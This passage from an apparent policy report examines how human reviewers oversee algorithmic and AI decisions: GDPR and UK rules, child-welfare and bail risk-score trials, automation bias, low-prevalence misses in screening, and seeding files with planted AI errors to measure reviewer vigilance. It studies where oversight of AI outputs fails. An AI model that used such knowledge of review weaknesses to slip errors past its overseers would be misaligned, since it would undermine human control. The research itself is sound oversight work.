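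The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official could have opened the file but never did.

Some organizations may also avoid the ordinary rules by describing their systems as "decision support". The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that many use this label. It cites a survey of AI adopters in which 84 percent said they checked automated outputs and 67 percent reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and do not show how often the checks changed a decision.

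The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI. Courts will have to take that code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

### Proposed changes to Article 22 in the EU

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a way that would make the contract exception easier to use. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) explains that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank with enough staff to assess every application could still argue that automatic refusals were necessary.

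The change has met resistance. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change's absence from a draft of the first compromise between member states in *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), but it is unclear how that position treats Article 22. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a law.

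### Proving that a lender drew strongly on a score

An applicant like OQ sees only one refusal and cannot tell how the lender treats other people with similar scores. A regulator can demand the lender's records. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they comply with its principles, so a lender that says its staff review every score is in a weak position if it has no evidence of this. If the claim is against the credit agency, however, the lender holds most of the evidence.

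A regulator could start by checking how often a lender's reviewers override the AI system. In 2019 the ICO suggested that organizations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Those reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated. The ICO also said that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalize them for an override, and a regulator could check the lender's staff policies for this protection.

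An overall override rate can hide the pattern that mattered in the SCHUFA case. Suppose a bank's policy is to refuse applicants whose score falls below a cutoff and approve the rest, but staff may override the score either way:

| Applicant's score | Applications | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cutoff | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Above the cutoff | 900 | 720 | 180 |

Staff overrode the score in 182 of 1,000 cases, but 180 of those overrides went against applicants with good scores. Applicants with low scores had only a 2 percent chance of approval, so the overrides are little evidence that staff judged them independently of the score.

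Even the 98 refusals do not prove that the bank relied on the score. The score and the loan officer's decisions may both have been based on the same unpaid loans, and an officer who never saw the score might have refused the same people.

A regulator could separate the two explanations by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose the bank refuses 30 percent of those just above it and 95 percent of those just below. If the two groups have similar incomes and debts, the score probably changes the outcome for about 65 percent of applicants near the cutoff. This method needs many applications and works poorly if the bank has no fixed cutoff. The CJEU did not specify what percentage would count as drawing "strongly" on a score.

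Time per case can show that a careful review was impossible. If three employees share 900 applications a day and each spends six hours on them, they have an average of 72 seconds per application. But the average can understate the time spent on refusals. Staff might approve 800 straightforward applications in 30 seconds each, leaving almost seven minutes for each of the 100 refusals. A regulator should therefore ask for the time spent on refusals.

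Written reasons are useful when a regulator can compare them across files. Suppose the bank says it refused a low-scoring applicant because she had been in her job for only five months. If it regularly approves high-scoring applicants with equally short employment, that is probably not why it refused her. The bank could reply that short employment matters more when someone also has large debts, so the regulator would need files that are similar in other respects. A single set of reasons is much weaker evidence, since the employee may have chosen them to fit the score.

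In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU relied on a finding about how banks generally respond to low scores, so someone challenging a score does not have to prove what a particular loan officer was thinking. The officer's conduct in the individual case matters more under the UK test, and the bank's general refusal rate cannot show whether the officer read that applicant's file.

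## Child-welfare screeners and judges who are given risk scores

An applicant like OQ can rarely find out how closely a lender follows credit scores. Researchers know more about how closely child-protection workers and judges follow risk scores, because some public agencies have opened their records or let researchers choose at random which cases come with a score.

### The fault in Allegheny County's tool

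Child-abuse hotlines in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, record about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county cannot investigate them all, so a call screener decides which calls to "screen in", meaning send an investigator to the family. A child can die if the screener misses a serious case, but needless investigations burden families.

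In August 2016 Allegheny County began showing screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates it from welfare, criminal justice and behavioral health records. It estimates how likely officials are to remove a child from the home, and how likely someone is to report the child again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, a screener can still close the call with a supervisor's approval.

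For a time the tool displayed some wrong scores, because database queries returned zeros in place of parts of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how screeners respond to wrong scores, which nobody could ethically test on purpose. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Their data include 11,802 calls on which screeners could decide whether to investigate. For some other allegations, such as sexual abuse, the law requires an investigation. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

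| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All calls, before and after the tool | About 45% |
| Corrected removal score of 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Corrected removal score of 18 or more, after the tool | 71% |
| Labeled mandatory | 66% |
| Labeled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |

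Screeners followed the mandatory label in 57 percent of the calls that carried it by mistake. The mistaken label misled them less often than that, because some of these calls would have needed an investigation anyway.

Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When calls should have carried the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score the tool displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later findings support those decisions. In the 11 to 15 range, the county opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Screeners did not clearly correct scores that were too high, except in the highest range.

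Screeners investigated many more of the most serious calls after the tool was introduced, even though the score it displayed seems to have made little difference to those decisions. This is hard to explain, but the tool may have drawn their attention to family history whatever the score.

Besides the score, screeners knew what the caller had alleged and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained later would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners that they did not need to open the records. A clearance adjudicator with time to read the credit report would be in a similar position, unlike one who received only a score.

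### Discretion and racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied the same tool in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues instead compared screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced. The share of Black children whose calls screeners screened in fell slightly, and the share for white children rose slightly. The two studies are compatible, because a tool can be more biased than its users and still leave the disparities in their decisions almost unchanged.

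A smaller racial gap does not prove that the decisions were better. Suppose a tool would screen in 70 percent of calls about Black children and 40 percent of calls about white children. If screeners ignored the tool in a random half of cases and tossed a coin instead, they would screen in 60 and 45 percent. The gap would halve even though the coin tosses used no information about the children. Researchers also have to find out whether the calls that screeners closed were safe to close.

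Discretion can also widen a gap, because officials may follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) studied this tendency, which they call **selective adherence**. Automation bias would not have the same effect, since a judge who followed every score would treat two people with equal scores alike.

American courts provide some evidence of unequal treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites further studies in which judges were harsher toward Black defendants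 than toward white defendants with the same risk score. These patterns fit selective adherence, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the person's race, because defendants with the same score can differ in ways the score does not measure.

### A randomized trial with a Wisconsin judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, soon after a person is arrested, a judge decides whether to release them on a written promise to return or to require cash bail, a deposit of money. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

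Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests from a trial that randomized whether the judge saw this material. The percentages below are calculated from their published case counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
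| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the tool slightly more often but still disagreed with it in about a quarter of cases. The overall use of bail hardly changed, so the tool mainly affected who had to pay.

Finding out whether these decisions were better is difficult, because nobody can observe how a person who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. This is called the **selective labels problem**, and it is the same obstacle that prevents DCSA from learning whether a clearance denial was necessary. Randomization offers a partial way around it. In each group,

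unnecessary bail = people who would behave if released − people released who did behave.

Each term is a share of all cases in the group. The first term on the right is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's equation from the other's. If the share of cases in which the person was released and behaved rises from 60 to 62 percent when the judge sees the score, the share with unnecessary bail must have fallen by two percentage points. The method works only if the score affects people's behavior solely through the judge's decision, which might not be true if defendants learn their scores.

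Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. They estimated the same for Llama 3, a language model that they gave the same facts about each person.

These are interim results from about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The test of Llama 3, an older model that worked from a short list of facts, is also a weak guide to current systems. However, the wider evidence is similar. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

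Whether the judge does better than the tool also depends on how harmful each kind of error is considered. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary bail order counted as at least 1.63 times as harmful as a wrongful release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these values the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool was never clearly better. Unlike a court that tries to avoid unnecessary bail, adjudicators under SEAD 4 accept wrongful denials to avoid wrongful approvals, so the Dane County result may not carry over to clearances.

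### A child-protection trial in Colorado

A larger trial in a Colorado county had a better outcome. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose families had been reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning and chose which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home within two years. Using the score was optional, but the teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of these cases.

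Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by later hospital records, not by whether workers agreed with the tool. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of possible maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but only just significant by the usual standard.

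The workers achieved this by choosing better which reports to investigate, not by obeying the score. They investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without it, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. When they had the score, the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm, and investigators found injuries more often in the children they visited.

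Workers with access to the score wrote more often in their notes about siblings, custody and what was new in the current report. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score may have helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the present allegation.

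The model had no access to that allegation, which the workers heard read aloud. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could receive a low score, although state law would require an investigation. A child with a long history could score 20 even when the new report described no abuse. Even a child who scored 20 had only a 48 percent chance of removal.

Several differences could explain why the score helped in Colorado but not in Dane County. The Colorado workers decided in groups and received a number, while the Dane County trial, as Grimon and Mills point out, evaluated a single judge, who received a recommended outcome. The trials also measured success differently. No one has varied these features separately, so the results do not prove that groups or scores without recommendations work better.

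### Advice from language models

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments in many fields, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average results divided by how widely individual results vary. The combination did better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

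The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but again worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). A reviewer who receives a language model's advice will therefore probably make better decisions than without it, but may still make worse ones than the model would alone.

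The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments cover a wide range of tasks, including creative work, so the averages cannot predict how well a clearance adjudicator would use an AI summary.

Vaccaro and colleagues found larger improvements over unaided humans in experiments where the AI explained its answer. This seems to contradict Green, who cites earlier studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations. Both findings can be true. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases:

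| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the reviewer accepts | 63 of 90 | 77 of 90 |
| Wrong answers that the reviewer rejects | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 68 | 79 |

In this invented example, the explanation makes the reviewer more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. This would look like a success in an experiment that reports only overall accuracy, even if the reviewer's job was to catch those mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their comparison does not establish cause, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

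### The case for letting the model decide

If a model is more accurate than the people who review it, their overrides may do more harm than good. Green cites many studies in which people rejected good advice and accepted bad advice, although the advice improved their predictions overall. In the 2026 meta-analysis, generative AI alone also outperformed humans alone on decision tasks.

The formula for override rates in the discussion of the "principal basis" test can make this argument precise. As before, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and *c* and *f* are the shares of wrong and correct outputs, respectively, that the reviewer overrides. For yes-or-no decisions, overrides reduce the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or

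*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If the model is wrong 30 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one to improve accuracy. The reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely if the error rate is 10 percent, and more than 49 times as likely if it is 2 percent. A reviewer whose overrides reduce errors with a mediocre model can therefore increase them with a good one.

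The Allegheny screeners might not pass this test. If a quarter of the mandatory labels were mistaken, the published rates would mean that screeners overrode 43 percent of the mistaken labels and about 31 percent of the correct ones. They would have been only 1.4 times as likely to override a mistaken label as a correct one, and the test requires more than 3 times.

But this calculation treats the corrected label as the right decision, which it may not have been. A screener who closed a call whose correct score was 19 may have known that an investigator had visited the family the week before. An apparent human error may be the use of private information, meaning facts available to the person but not to the model.

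Supporters of automation can reasonably reply that the agency should give the model those facts. Language models make this more practical because they can read a written allegation. In Colorado, however, the text of new reports never reached the servers where the model ran. Some information, such as how an applicant answers an unexpected question, may not exist until an interviewer asks the question.

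More data would not settle disagreements about the goal. The child-protection models predict removal from home, which is an official decision, not a direct measure of harm, so a model can predict it accurately and still reproduce past mistakes. The risk to a child also differs from the benefit of an investigation. Another visit may do much less for a high-risk family that already receives help than for a family whose circumstances have just changed. Grimon and Mills think the social workers in their study may have taken this into account.

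They estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have alone, on both children's safety and equal treatment. This evidence is indirect because legal and practical obstacles prevented them from letting the tool decide for a third group of families. Still, neither the Colorado nor the Wisconsin trial supports replacing people with the tools they used.

The argument for automation is stronger when everyone agrees on the goal, researchers can check the results, and the reviewer has little information that the model lacks. Green accepts this and would let a trustworthy algorithm do most or all of the work in decisions that need little discretion. He warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. An empty clearance file that meets every eVetting rule may be such a case, but a file with unexplained debts is not.

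### Green's objection to oversight policies

Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most of the evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can detect and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and being allowed to override a tool does not enable someone to tell when they should.

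His second objection is that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools acceptable. An agency can advertise an algorithm as more objective than its staff, then answer critics by pointing out that the staff make the final decision. When something goes wrong, the staff take the blame, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

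Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so if it isn't allowed to change any, there is no reason to use it. The same objection applies to OPM's condition that an official would reach the same result from the source documents. But a tool that changes no outcomes could still save time by helping officials find the relevant pages.

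He would require agencies to prove that oversight works before they adopt a tool. They would have to justify the algorithm in writing and test how people use it, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would rely on it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and agencies would keep monitoring the results.

Allegheny County commissioned an ethical analysis before it introduced its risk-scoring tool and an independent evaluation afterward, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). But an ethical analysis cannot show whether screeners will notice a wrong score.

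The main difficulty with Green's proposal is that an agency may struggle to gather good evidence in advance. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse. The Colorado trial used real cases, but it took 17 months and thousands of children to find a barely significant effect, so a small agency could not repeat it.

Delay can also harm children. If the Colorado estimates are right, some children in the group without the score suffered injuries that the tool could have helped prevent. Green answers that agencies can improve their decisions in other ways while they wait. He also argues that even perfect oversight would not justify a tool that violates people's rights, a claim that no trial of reviewers' accuracy could disprove.

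A randomized pilot would meet much of Green's demand while limiting the harm from a bad tool. DCSA could give adjudicators the AI's evidence package in a random half of cases. It could then apply the Dane County method to continuous vetting records of the people it approved to estimate how much the package changed unnecessary denials. Serious betrayals are too rare to measure this way, so the pilot would have to track more common problems, such as arrests or new defaults.

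## Airport baggage screening and the search for rare errors

Airports test their X-ray screeners during ordinary work by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of bags. A screener's task resembles that of an adjudicator using a fairly accurate AI tool, because both search a lot of harmless material for a rare problem.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the **low-prevalence effect**, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain the thing people are looking for.

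Wolfe and colleagues thought people who keep finding nothing stop searching too soon. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many misses were slips, in which people noticed the tool they were looking for just after answering "absent". They let half of their 20 volunteers press a key to correct the previous answer. When tools appeared in 2 percent of pictures, volunteers without the key missed 31 percent of the tools and those with it missed 10 percent. Adjudicators work far more slowly, but an agency could cheaply give them a short time to reopen a decision before it takes effect.

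Fleck and Mitroff had warned all the volunteers against answering "absent" out of habit, but those without the key still missed nearly a third of the rare tools. Telling reviewers to stay alert therefore probably does little.

Research from 2026 offers two explanations for why people miss rare targets, and each calls for a different remedy. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before answering "present" (*g* = −1.80, a very large shift), but their ability to tell targets from other objects was not reliably reduced. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true effect may be weaker. If this explanation is right, reviewers need to expect errors more often.

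In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people, after a quarter of their searches, whether they had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses, which would favor breaks and more varied work. The evidence is less direct because it relies on self-reports and the researchers could not assign anyone to be distracted.

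### Trained staff and slower work

Training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in people who had just qualified for the job. The screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They became better at detecting weapons in that set and remained better in the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

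Radiologists work more slowly than baggage screeners, but they also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. They missed 12 percent of the cancers, compared with 30 percent in the clinic, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The number of cancers may not explain the whole gap, since a special reading session also differs from a working day in other ways.

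How often each kind of target appears also matters. Players of a phone game about airport screening found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An adjudicator might therefore become good at noticing duplicated debts, which are fairly common, but still overlook a stranger's credit report attached to the file.

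Clearance files, nearly all of which end in approval, seem likely to produce the same habit. But reading a file differs from searching a picture, and reviewers could instead become too quick to see problems. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to count milder examples as belonging to it. Adjudicators seldom learn whether a decision was right either, so if serious debts became rare, they might start to treat a late phone bill as a serious concern. An agency would have to measure its own reviewers to know how their judgments had shifted.

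### Threat image projection

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection (TIP), which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual and then learns that the weapon was fictional. The system records the share of fictional weapons that each screener detects. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

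TIP may improve performance as well as measure it, by making weapons seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where students searched for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 ordinary searches. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches with a known T, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches, with no increase in false alarms.

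The benefit depended on how closely a target resembled the planted ones. In another experiment, students looked for two different letters, and one letter made up 80 percent of the planted targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent, while detection of the other rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

Feedback can help or harm, depending on when people receive it. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect in experiments that told people after every search whether they were right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. TIP gives feedback only about planted weapons, which reminds screeners that weapons do appear. An agency that copied the method should likewise give reviewers feedback only about planted cases, not after every clean file.

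There is less evidence from real airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with TIP detected more threats than those at airports without it, and found the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted TIP may have differed in other ways, and governments keep the performance data secret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

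TIP images are also not always believable. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport. About a third of the images looked physically wrong or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 percent of images of loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of images of bags. Screeners might learn to spot fakes instead of weapons, in which case the airport's 88 percent detection rate would overstate how well they find real weapons.

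Undercover tests give some reason for this suspicion. US screeners missed 13 percent of inspectors' test objects in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2001), and the government has withheld the results since 1997. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with TIP scores, because inspectors choose how to hide an object and sometimes carry it on their bodies.

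Another weakness of a detection rate is that a screener who called every bag dangerous would score 100 percent. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a test of 124 screeners in which half of the 128 images contained no prohibited item, so the test could reveal false alarms as well as misses.

### A worked example with seeded files

Seeded cases would do for adjudicators what TIP does for screeners. Suppose an agency mixes 100 files with planted AI errors into its reviewers' normal work, and the reviewers catch 60. Their true catch rate could differ from 60 percent because another 100 files might have gone slightly better or worse. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of seeded files, the Wilson method gives a 95 percent range of

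(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96. For 60 out of 100, this is about 50 to 69 percent.

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 2 percent of 10,000 real files. At a catch rate of 60 percent, reviewers would correct 120 of the 200 errors and let 80 through. Across the whole range of catch rates, between about 62 and 100 would pass. Without the seeded files, the agency would know only that reviewers had corrected 120 errors, and might conclude that the review was working well.

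The same 100 files are too few to measure individual reviewers accurately. If ten reviewers each receive ten, someone who catches six could have a true detection rate anywhere from 31 to 83 percent. An agency that disciplined reviewers on so few cases would often punish them for bad luck.

The agency would have to seed more files to improve attention than to measure it. Adding 100 seeded errors to 10,000 files raises the share of files with an error only from 2 to 3 percent. The agency would need to add about 890 to reach 10 percent. Even at that frequency, Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 19 percent of the tools when they could not correct their answers.

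An agency could also use seeded files to find out which of two evidence package designs works better, by planting the same errors in both and comparing how many errors reviewers catch with each. Reviewers' own ratings may not identify the better design. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024), 177 experts used a face-matching tool or a text summarizer, each in two versions. Designs that followed US intelligence standards on things like sourcing and uncertainty generally earned higher ratings, and experts tended to trust the designs they rated highly. But Salehi and colleagues caution that high ratings may not lead to better joint performance. Reviewers might, for example, like having a link beside every claim but never open the links.

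### Realistic files that affect no one

A believable test clearance file is much harder to make than a test X-ray image. Its questionnaire, credit report, interview notes and bank statements must agree, except where the planted error requires them to differ. If the invented employer has no website, or the dates are too tidy, experienced adjudicators may recognize the file as a test and read it more carefully than usual.

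The best starting point is probably a closed case with the identifying details changed. The agency could then plant mistakes that its AI has made and that auditors found by reading complete files without the AI's package. The set should include errors both against the applicant and in their favor. For the applicant with the hospital bill, one version might omit the repayment agreement and another might omit the unexplained credit card debt. Some files in the set should contain no error, so that the agency can count the correct outputs that reviewers reject.

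Becker and colleagues' finding about resemblance limits what such a set of planted errors can achieve. If every planted error is a duplicated debt, reviewers will probably get better at noticing duplicated debts, but their score would not show whether they would catch a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

An agency must never plant an error in a live application. If the reviewer missed it, a real person could lose a job. Even if the reviewer caught it, the correction could delay the decision or leave a false allegation in the record. Files with planted errors should be separate copies that the software cannot turn into official decisions. The system also has to reveal the test before a reviewer's questions reach a real bank, employer or investigator. Closed cases contain medical and financial details, so changing the names may not protect the people in them.

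Reviewers should know that seeded files exist, but not which ones they are. A secret program would damage trust when someone discovered it, and knowing that errors are present may itself help reviewers find them.

### Other ways to keep reviewers engaged

A reviewer can record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some participants decided first, while others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least. In clearance work, deciding first would mean reading the source documents without the AI's package, which would lose most of the time the AI saves. An agency could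 do this for a random 5 percent of files to learn how often the AI and an independent reviewer disagree.

**Forced pauses** are easy to introduce, but the evidence from visual search is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a compulsory delay did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, while Caruso and colleagues cite one in which a delay reduced the shift toward answering "absent". A reviewer can easily spend a pause thinking about something else. Prompts, such as a list of unopened documents, may do no better. In other experiments that Becker and colleagues describe, volunteers did not search more thoroughly when an eye tracker showed them which areas they had not yet looked at.

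A written reason gives an appeal judge something to test, and it takes perhaps three minutes to write, or 500 hours across 10,000 files. It is less useful for catching errors, because a reviewer who never saw the repayment agreement can write an honest and coherent reason that leaves it out.

**Blind second review.** Two reviewers who each catch 60 percent of errors independently would together catch 84 percent and miss 32 of the 200. If 30 percent of the errors are omissions that nobody could notice from the AI's package, each reviewer could still catch 60 percent overall by finding six in seven of the rest, but together they would catch only about 69 percent. The second reviewer should therefore work from the source documents without knowing the first reviewer's decision. Becker and colleagues report mixed results for double reading and warn that it may be prohibitively expensive. For breast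 screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases did not detect more cancers than double screening, so seeding does not justify dropping a second reader where the stakes warrant one.

**Rotation and workload limits.** US airport screeners have worked at the X-ray machine for at most 30 minutes at a time, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) could not establish where that limit came from. Adjudicators need longer than that for some single files, so the same limit would make no sense for them. Dewis and colleagues did not test rotation, but their mind-wandering results support changing tasks in principle. A limit on files per day is simpler to justify, because reviewers cannot check documents they have no time to open. It would mean a longer queue or more staff.

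**Practice without AI.** Reviewers who always receive a prepared package may lose the ability to piece together a case themselves. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. After the introduction, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent in examinations without AI. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Regularly working on files without AI would guard against the same loss among adjudicators, and these could be the same 5 percent of files on which reviewers judge first. New staff need more of these files because they have not yet built the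 skill.

### What an override rate can show

An agency that cannot afford these tests may be tempted to count overrides instead. In this invented example, four reviewers each receive the same 10,000 AI outputs, of which 200 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | AI errors corrected | Correct outputs changed | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the documents | 190 | 180 | 10 | 30 |
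| Reacts to anything unusual | 190 | 40 | 150 | 310 |
| Overrides one file in ten at random | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The two reviewers with 190 overrides look identical in the agency's statistics, but one leaves ten times as many errors as the other. The reviewer with the most overrides does the most damage and may not have read anything. If managers rewarded a high override rate, reviewers could raise theirs by rejecting outputs they had no reason to doubt. In clearance work, where doubt counts against the applicant, some of those overrides would probably become wrongful denials.

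A low or falling rate is just as ambiguous, because it can mean either that the software is accurate or that the reviewer is inattentive.

Seeded files make the rate more useful. If an agency has measured *c* and *f*, the shares of wrong and correct outputs that reviewers override, it can rearrange the earlier formula to estimate the AI's own error rate, *e*:

*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

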